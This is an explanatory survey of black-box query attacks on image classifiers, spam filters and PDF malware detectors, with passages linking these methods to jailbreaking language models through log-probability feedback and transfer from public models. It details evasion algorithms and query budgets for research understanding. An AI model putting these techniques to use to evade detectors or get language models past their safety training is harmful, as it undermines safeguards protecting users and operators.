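# Black-box query attacks on image classifiers and object detectors, and their descendants in language-model jailbreaking

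## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

A query attack, also called a black-box attack, makes a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output without access to the model's internal weights. The attacker sends an input, reads the answer and uses it to adjust the next input. Each input and its answer count as one query, and researchers measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries. Most of the literature concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Later work extends the method to object detectors, which also mark where each object lies in a picture, and to the language models behind chat assistants. The amount of information in each answer largely determines how many queries an attack needs and which algorithms it can use.

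### Classifiers and perturbations

An image classifier is a function F from pixel values to class scores. Its input x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of a grey image and three for each pixel of a colour image. Its output F(x) is a list with one number per class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that the last step is usually the softmax function, which turns raw outputs called logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The classifier's label is the class with the largest number. Many papers call these numbers probabilities, but Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, warn that very often they are not, so a score of 0.9 need not mean that the model is right nine times in ten. This hardly matters to an attacker, as long as the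 score changes when the input does.

An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ, made by adding a perturbation δ, usually small, to an input x so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) adds the condition that x′ should still resemble a valid input to a human. The perturbation can be very small. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a Google image network, misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

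Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. The L2 distance is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. The two measures can rank perturbations in opposite orders. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives 1.0 on both measures, while changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of about 3.9. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

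Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label, such as "piano" for a picture of a bagel. With a thousand classes, 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one does for a targeted attack, so a targeted result is stronger evidence.

### The first reports

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack on support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by a boundary with as wide a gap as possible) and small neural networks. Each classifier computes one number g(x) for an input x, positive if it judges the input malicious and negative if legitimate. The attack changes the input step by step to lower g(x), and pulls it back whenever it moves beyond a fixed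 distance from the original. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack turned a "3" into an image that the classifier labeled a "7", although the image looked only faintly like one.

The more practical target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords, but 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. Neural networks were harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions of g, where the slope is close to zero and the descent stops almost at once. When they added a term that drew the input towards known legitimate files, many of the stalled attacks could proceed. The networks had therefore seemed robust partly because the attack had failed. The same pattern appeared later as gradient masking, in which a defence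 makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep image networks and gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the closest image, in L2 distance, that received a chosen wrong label. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance and the network's loss, which is small when the network favours the chosen label. They varied the weight until the distance was as small as possible. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this work as the first attack on deep image classifiers, while Li and colleagues credit both papers with identifying the problem.

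Some of the perturbed photographs looked identical to the originals. A perturbed image often also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, which later let attackers attack a network without querying it.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Suppose that a model's score is linear: it multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products. An attacker may change every pixel by at most e. The most damaging choice raises each pixel that has a positive weight by e and lowers each pixel that has a negative weight by e (or the reverse, to push the score down). Every pixel then contributes e × |wᵢ| in the same direction, and the score moves by

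e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

which equals e times the average absolute weight times the number of pixel values. The L-infinity distance stays at e however large the image is, while the movement of the score grows with n.

The table below shows this for e = 0.01 and weights that all have absolute value 0.1, ignoring each pixel's limits of 0 and 1. The last line gives the typical movement when a coin toss decides each pixel's direction.

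| | 28 × 28, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 784 | 150,528 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Score movement, worst direction | 0.78 | 150.5 |
| Score movement, random direction | about 0.03 | about 0.39 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of size, because models with more inputs tend to have smaller weights. If the larger model's weights shrink until their Euclidean length equals that of the smaller model's weights, the worst-case movement is about 10.9, still fourteen times the movement for the small image.

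For query attacks, the gap between the last two lines matters more. Random noise mostly cancels itself out, so in the large image the worst direction is 388 times as effective. The attacker doesn't know this direction, but even a rough estimate helps a lot. If all weights have the same magnitude, guessing the right sign for 60% of the pixel values yields a fifth of the full movement, or about 30 in the large image, compared with 0.39 for noise.

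Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, which left the digits readable to people. Deep networks are not linear, but the researchers argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. As evidence, they changed each value in a photograph by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and GoogLeNet, another Google network, gave it a different label.

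### The gradient and projected gradient descent

For a nonlinear network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It is a list of n numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value alone increases. An attacker who has the model can compute the whole list with one forward pass and one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size e in the direction given by the signs of these numbers.

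One long step is crude, because the gradient at the original image describes the network only nearby. The standard attack with full access takes many short steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent, the yardstick of the field. In its L-infinity form it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the distance limit ε around it.
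2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: return any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the edge of the permitted range, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, and if the attack fails, start again from another random point.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and Π the projection. For example, if a pixel started at 0.50 and may change by at most 0.03, the projection moves it back to 0.53 after a step to 0.54. This formula is for an untargeted attack, which increases the loss for the true class. A targeted attack instead decreases the loss for the class the attacker chose. The algorithm of Biggio and colleagues already used a step followed by a projection.

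More steps and restarts make an attack stronger, up to a point. Mądry and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that they had trained on adversarial examples to resist attack, using a perturbation limit of 0.3. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% after the one-step attack, 93.2% after 40 steps and 89.3% after 100 steps with 20 restarts. They also ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence was experimental, and they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

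Many query attacks follow this loop and replace only step 2. For instance, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran projected gradient descent on a gradient estimate computed from the model's answers. The update uses only the signs of the estimate, so the estimate need not be precise.

### The margin

An attacker also needs a number to reduce, usually the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. If a classifier gives a picture of a cat 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", the margin is 0.50. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead reduces the highest score among the non-target classes minus the target's score.

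The true class's score alone is a poorer guide than the margin. If the true class is "cat" and it scores 0.40, the classifier is still right when "dog" and "fox" score 0.30 each (a margin of 0.10), but wrong when "dog" scores 0.45 (a margin of −0.05). Cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers, is the same in both cases because it depends only on the true class's score. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, as Li and colleagues present it, the attacker minimises the squared L2 distance plus a constant times the margin, counting any negative margin as zero. Once the label has changed, the attacker therefore works only on making the perturbation smaller.

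### Levels of feedback

An attacker needs at least two class scores to compute a margin, and many services return fewer. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with commercial services. Clarifai's detector of unsafe images returned one probability per picture, which determined both scores because there were only two classes. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a varying number of top classes, and these did not add up to 1. Google Photos labeled users' pictures without giving any scores.

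| What the attacker receives | Kind of attack | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, through access to the weights | Gradient-based (white-box) | Gradients of a model with public weights |
| Scores for all classes | Score-based | Log-probabilities of all possible next tokens |
| Scores for the k highest-ranked classes | Score-based, in the partial-information setting | Log-probabilities of the few likeliest tokens |
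| The label only | Decision-based (hard-label) | The reply itself: a refusal or an answer |
| Nothing before the final attempt | Transfer | Nothing before the final attempt |

Each row of the table removes information that attacks in the rows above rely on. When the attacker sees all the scores, almost any small change to the image changes the margin slightly, so the attacker can tell whether a step helped. In the partial-information setting, a targeted attacker may start without a score to raise, because the target class's score is hidden when it falls outside the top k. When the attacker sees only the label, it stays the same across large regions of the input space and changes only where those regions meet, at the decision boundary. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on their own substitute for the target, called a surrogate model, and then tries it on the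 target.

The same scale applies to language models. Given a text, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give output that its developers trained or configured it to refuse. As a harmless example, suppose an assistant must never name a colour, and someone asks it about the sky. The most likely first words of its reply are "Sorry", with probability 0.90, and "Blue", with 0.06, so their log-probabilities differ by 2.7. After the question is reworded, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.25, and the difference falls to 1.0. The most likely reply is still a refusal, but an attacker who can read log-probabilities can tell that the rewording helped, while one who sees only text may well get two refusals and not learn which wording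 came closer.

The analogy is loose in one respect, because a reply, unlike a class label, can be ambiguous. It may comply only in part, or comply without being useful, so a person or another program has to judge whether the attack succeeded. A safety classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs, gives a clearer yes-or-no result.

### Measuring an attack

The success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. The query budget is the number of queries after which the attacker gives up on an input, and the median number of queries is the number that half of the counted attacks do not exceed. Ilyas and colleagues reported the success rate and median number of queries for targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. In the two more restricted settings, the attacker saw only the top class.

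| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The success rates differ by less than ten percentage points, but the median attack takes more than 200 times as many queries with labels only as with all scores. At Clarifai's price at the time, $2.40 or more per thousand queries, the median attack would cost about $28 with all scores and about $6,500 with labels only. The label-only figures come from 100 images and the others from 1,000, so the 90% success rate is the least certain of the three.

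A success rate without a query budget therefore doesn't show whether an attack is practical. The ranking of two methods can also change with the budget. One may succeed on 60 of 100 images within a thousand queries and then stop improving, while another succeeds on 20 by that point and 95 after a hundred thousand. Median query counts can also mislead when researchers compute them only over successful attacks, because a method that fails on every difficult image will appear to need few queries.

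The distance limit matters just as much, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out. No classifier could label that square correctly, so success under such a limit is not evidence of a weakness in the model. The classifier's ordinary mistakes can also inflate an attack's success rate. The version of Inception v3 that Ilyas and colleagues attacked classified 78% of images correctly, so an untargeted attack evaluated on all images would start with a success rate of about 22% before sending any queries.

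## 2004 to 2017: probing simple filters and copying the target model

Spam filters were among the first classifiers that researchers attacked systematically. By the early 2000s, spammers were adding harmless words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation, and operators kept adjusting their filters in response. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this contest in *Adversarial Classification* as a game between a filter and an attacker who knows everything about the filter.

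Their filter used naive Bayes, which scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in spam to its probability in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a message is 4.5 above the threshold, and adding "syllabus" lowers the total by 3 and adding "seminar" lowers it by 2. Adding both words gets the message through. An attacker who wants to add as few words as possible should start with those that lower the total most.

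Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on the archive of a linguistics mailing list, which contained 481 spam messages. One filter missed 94 of them in their original form, and all 481 once the attacker could add up to 20 words to each. A filter designed to account for the attacker's strategy missed only 93, but it required knowing the attacker's penalty for each change.

Another experiment ran the game for many rounds, and the attacker no longer knew the current filter. After each round, the attacker trained a naive Bayes model on the filter's outputs and planned the next attack against that copy. The copy performed about as well as the filter. It was already a surrogate model, though the filter's answers came from ordinary rounds of the game rather than from inputs designed to probe it.

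### Evading a linear filter with yes-or-no answers

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge of the filter, and had them learn about it through queries instead. A spammer can open an account with an email provider, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. Each test reveals only whether the message got through, so this would later be called a decision-based attack. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and knows the penalty for each possible change. The attacker then tries to find the version of the blocked message that gets through with the lowest total penalty, without the number of queries growing unmanageably as the number of features increases.

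Lowd and Meek showed how to do this for linear filters. Take a filter with two features, a and b, that blocks a message when 3a + b exceeds 6. The attacker doesn't know these numbers but can find them by binary search:

1. Set b to 0 and search for the crossing along a, between 0 and 8. The filter blocks a = 4, passes a = 2, and blocks a = 3 and a = 2.5. The crossing is at 2.
2. Set a to 0 and search along b. The filter passes b = 4 and b = 6, and blocks b = 7 and b = 6.5. The crossing is at 6.
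3. Compare the distances. A feature with a large weight reaches the threshold sooner, so the weights are in the ratio 1/2 to 1/6, or 3 to 1.

The scale of the weights is unknown, but this doesn't matter, because a filter that blocks when 6a + 2b exceeds 12 makes the same decisions. Each query halves the interval that contains the crossing, so ten queries per feature narrow it from a width of 8 to less than 0.01. A filter with a thousand features would take about 10,000 queries at that precision.

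The attacker can use the weights to choose which feature to change. Suppose the spammer's preferred message has a = 2 and b = 6, which gives a total of 12. Lowering a by 2 or b by 6 would bring the total down to 6. If each unit of change does the same damage to the message, lowering a does a third as much damage as lowering b. If a unit of a does four times as much damage as a unit of b, lowering b is better, because it does 6 units of damage instead of 8. With a linear filter and damage that adds up in this way, the attacker never needs to change more than one feature.

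The general algorithm can't rely on a message with all features at zero getting through. It changes the blocked message's features one at a time to match those of the legitimate message, until the filter lets it through. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then adjusts that feature to get close to the decision boundary and searches along all the other features from there.

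Words are harder than continuous features because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so there are no intermediate values to search. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's output is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They still found a practical attack, which starts from the legitimate message and lists its differences from the spammer's preferred message. The attack then repeatedly undoes one difference, or replaces two differences with one, and keeps the result if the filter still accepts it. If all changes cost the same, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

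The researchers trained naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, both linear, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled by hand. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

| Filter | Words available to the attacker | Median changes | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 |
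| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 |

A shorter word list cut the number of queries by about nine-tenths but required a few more changes. In every combination, the median message needed at most 17% more changes than the optimum. These medians exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the attack never found a first word that mattered. The filters were also the researchers' own, and sending a quarter of a million test messages to a real provider would be conspicuous. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they expected knowledge of spam to reduce the number of queries considerably.

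### Curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results to some filters with curved boundaries. The extension requires either the blocked or the permitted inputs to form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Linear filters meet this condition, and so do detectors that accept everything inside a sphere of normal behaviour and flag the rest.

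When the blocked set is convex, the attacker can rule out many inputs at once. With two features, all changes of total size at most C form a diamond around the original input, and each of its four corners changes only one feature. If the filter blocks all four corners, convexity implies that it blocks the whole diamond, so evasion requires a change larger than C. If one corner gets through, the attacker has an evading input with a change of size C. The attacker then makes C larger or smaller and repeats the test. With D features the diamond has 2D corners, so ten rounds with a thousand features take at most 20,000 queries.

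The attacker never learns the shape of the whole boundary. Nelson and colleagues stressed this because reconstructing a general convex boundary can take exponentially many queries in the number of features. A refined version of their search also needed fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method on linear filters, so copying the classifier was unnecessary even where it was possible.

Their other results were less favourable to the attacker. When the permitted set is convex, it may touch the diamond between the corners, and the number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of D. For a thousand features that is about 10¹⁵ queries, more than any attacker could send. If the attacker measures changes by L2 distance, as many image attacks do, even a convex blocked set can require exponentially many queries.

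Deep networks fall outside both theories. Their boundaries bend, so a ratio of weights measured at one place may not hold at another, and neither side of the boundary has to be convex. For example, a filter might block everything except two small squares centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the attacker starts from (0, 0). All four corners of a diamond of size 2 around the start are blocked, but the point (1, 1), which lies on the diamond's edge, gets through. The corner test would wrongly conclude that no input in the diamond gets through. An attacker who queries a deep network may well still succeed, but has no guarantee that the change they find is close to the smallest one that works.

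### Evolving malicious PDF files

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, searched by trial and error, without such guarantees. They attacked two detectors of malicious PDF files. PDFrate, a collection of 1,000 decision trees, returned the share of trees that classified a file as malicious. Hidost, a support vector machine, returned the file's distance from its decision boundary. The attacker saw these scores but not how the detectors computed them.

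Unlike Biggio and colleagues, who had only added material to PDF files, Xu and colleagues allowed deletions as well and discarded the files that broke. Their method was a form of genetic programming, which imitates evolution by mutation and selection:

1. Make a population of 48 variants of a malicious file by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing parts of it, taking the new parts from harmless PDFs.
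2. Open each variant in an isolated virtual machine and check that it still makes the same network requests as the original.
3. Query the detector with the variants and read their scores.
4. Stop if a working variant counts as harmless. Otherwise keep the variants with the best scores, replace the broken ones, mutate again and return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

This is close to the random search that later attacks applied to images, except that it keeps a population of candidates. The method evaded both detectors with all 500 files in the test. The attack on PDFrate took about a week on one desktop computer, partly because every variant had to run in a virtual machine. One mutation that inserted a single page was enough for 155 of the 500 files. In one case, inserting a few pages lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below its usual threshold of 0.5. Sequences of mutations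 that worked on one file often worked on others, so the search reused them.

Hidost's result is more telling because its developers designed it to resist evasion. In their own test, it missed 28 of 5,000 malicious files before an attack and 30 after what they considered the strongest possible imitation of harmless files. Xu and colleagues' 500 test files were a narrow selection from an archive of 10,980, mainly because most of the others showed no network activity in the virtual machine. They argued that this selection should not affect the conclusion, because an attacker could easily build a suitable test for their own malware.

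### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Xu and colleagues' search needed the target's scores, and by 2016 the standard attacks on image networks needed its gradients. An attacker who saw only labels had neither. Building a copy of the target, called a surrogate, seemed to solve this, because the attacker has full access to the surrogate's scores and gradients, and adversarial examples that fool it often fool the target too.

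Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed this transfer to similarities in what different models learn. If two models trained for the same task give similar weights to the pixels, a perturbation that pushes one model's score in a harmful direction does the same to the other's. The weights need not match closely, since a perturbation along even a rough estimate of the worst direction moves a score far more than noise does. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow found in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) that examples also transferred between different kinds of model, such as logistic regression, decision trees and deep networks, so the attacker didn't need to know the target's design.

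What the attacker lacked was training data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had the target label images that the attacker generated:

1. Collect a small set of images of the right kind, for instance ten examples of each handwritten digit.
2. Query the target with each image and record its label.
3. Train the surrogate on these images and labels.
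4. For each image, compute how the surrogate's score for the recorded label changes with each pixel value. Shift every pixel value by a fixed step according to the sign of that gradient, and add the new image to the set.
5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Make adversarial examples against the finished surrogate and send them to the target.

For every image x, step 4 adds x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x)), where F_c is the surrogate's score for the label c that the target gave x, and λ is the step size. The new images needn't look like real digits. They explore the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, where the target's labels are most likely to correct the surrogate's mistakes about the decision boundary. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

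The researchers tested the attack on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained deep networks on data its customers uploaded. After about 6,400 queries, the target misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples made with the surrogate. The surrogate labeled only about 81% of ordinary test digits correctly, so the attack worked even with a mediocre copy. Digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89% of the adversarial examples made with logistic regression surrogates, using 800 queries each.

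The attacker makes these queries once and can then use the surrogate to produce any number of adversarial examples without further queries, whereas a direct attack such as that of Ilyas and colleagues needs new queries for every image. The results on hosted services have limited generality because the researchers had uploaded the training data themselves, the task had only ten classes, and the attack was untargeted and allowed large changes to the pixels.

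### Where copying failed

The method scales poorly to photographs. ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, has a thousand classes. With ten starting images per class, six rounds of doubling would require 640,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that targeted attacks with surrogates needed on the order of millions of queries against an ImageNet classifier.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, avoided this work by using public networks already trained on ImageNet as surrogates. Untargeted examples made on one network often fooled another. Targeted examples hardly ever made another network predict the chosen label, though it might still misclassify the image. An untargeted perturbation only has to move the image out of the true class's region, and the boundaries of that region were similar across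 networks. Moving the image into the chosen class's region is less likely to work on another network because different networks arrange the surrounding regions differently.

Their remedy was to attack several surrogates at once. If pᵢ(x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target class, the attacker minimises

−log(α₁p₁(x′) + … + αₖpₖ(x′)) + λ · d(x, x′),

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1, d measures the size of the perturbation and λ sets how much that size counts. With two equally weighted surrogates, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 average 0.50 and give a first term of 0.69. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.90 give 0.11. The attack therefore favours perturbations that work on all the surrogates over those that exploit a peculiarity of one, and a perturbation that several networks share is more likely to work on a further network. In tests with five networks, the researchers attacked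 four together and tried the results on the fifth. Targeted transfer improved greatly, but fewer than half of the examples received the chosen label.

They also tried the ensemble's images on Clarifai's image-labeling service, whose network and training data they didn't know. This was a harder test than the digit classifiers, because the researchers hadn't supplied the training data and the service's labels differed from ImageNet's. A targeted attack therefore counted as a success if Clarifai returned a label close in meaning to the target, which leaves some room for judgement. Ilyas and colleagues cite a success rate of 18% for the targeted attack.

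A transfer attack also gives the attacker no way to correct a failure, because the surrogates provide no information about how the target differs from them. Researchers therefore began estimating the target's gradient from its outputs for targeted attacks on large classifiers. Surrogates still helped them choose which queries to send, and transfer later returned in jailbreaking, where attackers optimise strings of text on public language models and try them on closed ones.

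## 2016 to 2018: estimating gradients from confidence scores

A surrogate gives the attacker the gradients of a different model. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the target's own gradient by changing a pixel, sending the new image and measuring how much the score changes. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) showed that even a crude version of this method works.

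They began with a test that needs only the label. They set one randomly chosen pixel to an extreme value and checked whether the label changed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes, this worked for almost 80% of the pixels at the largest setting. That setting lay far outside the range of valid pixel values, so the results were not real images. To stay within the range, the researchers chose the pixels more carefully, with the help of the true class's score:

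1. Pick a random tenth of the image's pixels.
2. Change each of them strongly, one at a time, and record the true class's score.
3. Find the five pixels that lowered the score most, and change those five in the image, keeping their values valid.
4. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise return to step 2 with the pixels in small squares around those five, for at most 150 rounds.

On a 224 by 224 image, the first round takes about 5,000 queries and each later round at most about 500, so a full run can take about 80,000. The attack raised one ImageNet network's error rate from 58% to 94%, changing an average of only 0.43% of the pixels in each successful image. It therefore caused the network to misclassify about 85% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with only about 48% for a 19-layer network.

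Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan described each round as an implicit approximation to the gradient, and they compared it with the true gradient. About 23% of the pixels the search chose were among the 10% with the largest true gradients, whereas random selection would give 10%. The search found some influential pixels but made little use of how much each one mattered.

### Finite differences

A finite difference turns two queries into a number for one pixel's influence. Let f be the quantity that the attacker wants to lower, h a small step, and eᵢ the change that adds 1 to pixel value i and leaves the others alone. If f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of f with respect to that pixel value, then for small h

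f(x + heᵢ) ≈ f(x) + hf′ + ½h²f″

f(x − heᵢ) ≈ f(x) − hf′ + ½h²f″.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels both f(x) and the curvature term, which leaves the symmetric difference:

f′ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h.

The error of the symmetric difference shrinks in proportion to h². The error of a one-sided difference, which compares f(x + heᵢ) with f(x), shrinks only in proportion to h. For example, the function f(t) = t³ has a slope of 0.75 at t = 0.5. With h = 0.1, the symmetric difference gives 0.76 and the one-sided difference gives 0.91. A smaller h helps only if the scores are precise enough. If a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, both queries may return the same score, which makes the estimated slope zero.

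The main obstacle is the number of pixel values. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values. At two queries per value, a single gradient takes 536,406 queries. At Clarifai's price of $2.40 per thousand queries, each gradient would cost about $1,290, and projected gradient descent may need hundreds of them.

### ZOO

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences practical by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, ZOO minimises the squared L2 distance plus a constant times the margin. Carlini and Wagner computed the margin from logits, which a black-box attacker can't see, so ZOO uses the logarithms of the confidence scores instead.

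The logarithm matters when one class dominates. In the hardest test, Inception v3 gave a picture of a bagel a score of 0.97 for "bagel" and 0.000006 for the target class, "grand piano". If a change to the image doubles the piano's score, the difference between the two scores falls by about 0.000006, which is easy to lose in rounding, while the difference between their logarithms falls from 12.0 to 11.3.

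To save queries, ZOO uses coordinate descent. It picks a pixel value at random, estimates its slope with two queries and changes that value without estimating the slopes of the other 268,202. In practice the researchers updated 128 values at a time, which took 256 queries per iteration. Adam, an optimisation rule that keeps a running average of past slopes, set the size of each change.

ZOO can also shrink the attack space by optimising a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values to adjust, and enlarging it to the size of the image by interpolation. The image keeps its full resolution, but the perturbation can no longer contain fine detail, and for some images no perturbation this coarse succeeds. ZOO therefore has a hierarchical version, which starts at 32 by 32 and moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 when progress slows. The larger grids contain up to 49,152 values,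 many of which have little effect, so ZOO uses importance sampling to choose values more often from regions where the perturbation has already grown large. These regions tend to lie near the main object.

Chen and colleagues compared ZOO on small images with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had full access to the target, and with attacks through a surrogate trained by the method of Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues. The table gives the success rates; MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits.

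| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, full access | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Surrogate, one gradient step | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Surrogate, Carlini-Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

ZOO's perturbations were also nearly as small as those of the attack with full access. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distance was 0.40 for ZOO and 0.38 for the full-access attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack through the surrogate averaged 5.74, although the surrogate had the same design as the target, which should have helped.

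The comparison is less fair in another respect, because ZOO uses all the scores, while the surrogate method uses only labels and needs far fewer queries. Chen and colleagues reported running times for these tests rather than query counts. Their settings allowed up to 3,000 iterations on a digit, or 768,000 queries, and allowed them to repeat the run up to nine times to find the best constant.

ImageNet was the harder test because training a surrogate for it was impractical. With the small attack space and a limit of 1,500 iterations, untargeted ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. It used at most 384,000 queries per image, fewer than estimating a single full gradient would require. However, its perturbations were larger than those of the attack with full access, with a mean L2 distance of 1.20 compared with 0.37.

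The researchers reported a targeted attack on only one ImageNet image, a bagel, which they chose because the untargeted attack had failed on it. ZOO first made the network classify the image as a grand piano after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries. By the end, the piano's score was only a little over 0.6%, but no other class scored higher. The attack failed without the hierarchical scheme, and it took about 2,200 more iterations without importance sampling. One image is little evidence of how often such an attack succeeds, and few attackers could send millions of queries for each picture.

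### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixel values at once, in random directions. They took their gradient estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimising a function without its derivatives.

Let F(x) be the target class's score, which the attacker wants to raise. NES replaces F with its average over noisy copies of the image,

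F_σ(x) = E[F(x + σu)],

where u is a list of n independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, σ sets the strength of the noise, and E stands for the average over all possible u. This smooths out the small bumps in F. It also gives a gradient that the attacker can estimate from scores alone. Write θ = x + σu for a noisy copy. Moving x does not change the score of any particular θ, only how likely that θ is. If π(θ) is the probability density of the noisy copies, its gradient with respect to x is π(θ) · (θ − x)/σ², which equals π(θ) · u/σ. Averaging the scores with these weights gives

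∇F_σ(x) = E[F(x + σu) · u] / σ.

The attacker can therefore send noisy copies of the image, multiply each random direction by the score it led to, and average the results.

Used directly, this formula is very noisy. If the score is 0.5 everywhere nearby and σ is 0.001, the true gradient is zero, but each sample contributes 500u. The contributions cancel only after a huge number of samples. Ilyas and colleagues removed this noise by sampling in opposite pairs. Since −u is as likely as u, they queried both and used the difference. With m pairs, the estimate is

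ĝ = (1/m) · Σⱼ uⱼ · [F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)] / 2σ.

A flat score now contributes exactly zero. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) note in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the same work, that the fraction is a finite difference. It measures the slope along a random direction uⱼ instead of along one pixel value.

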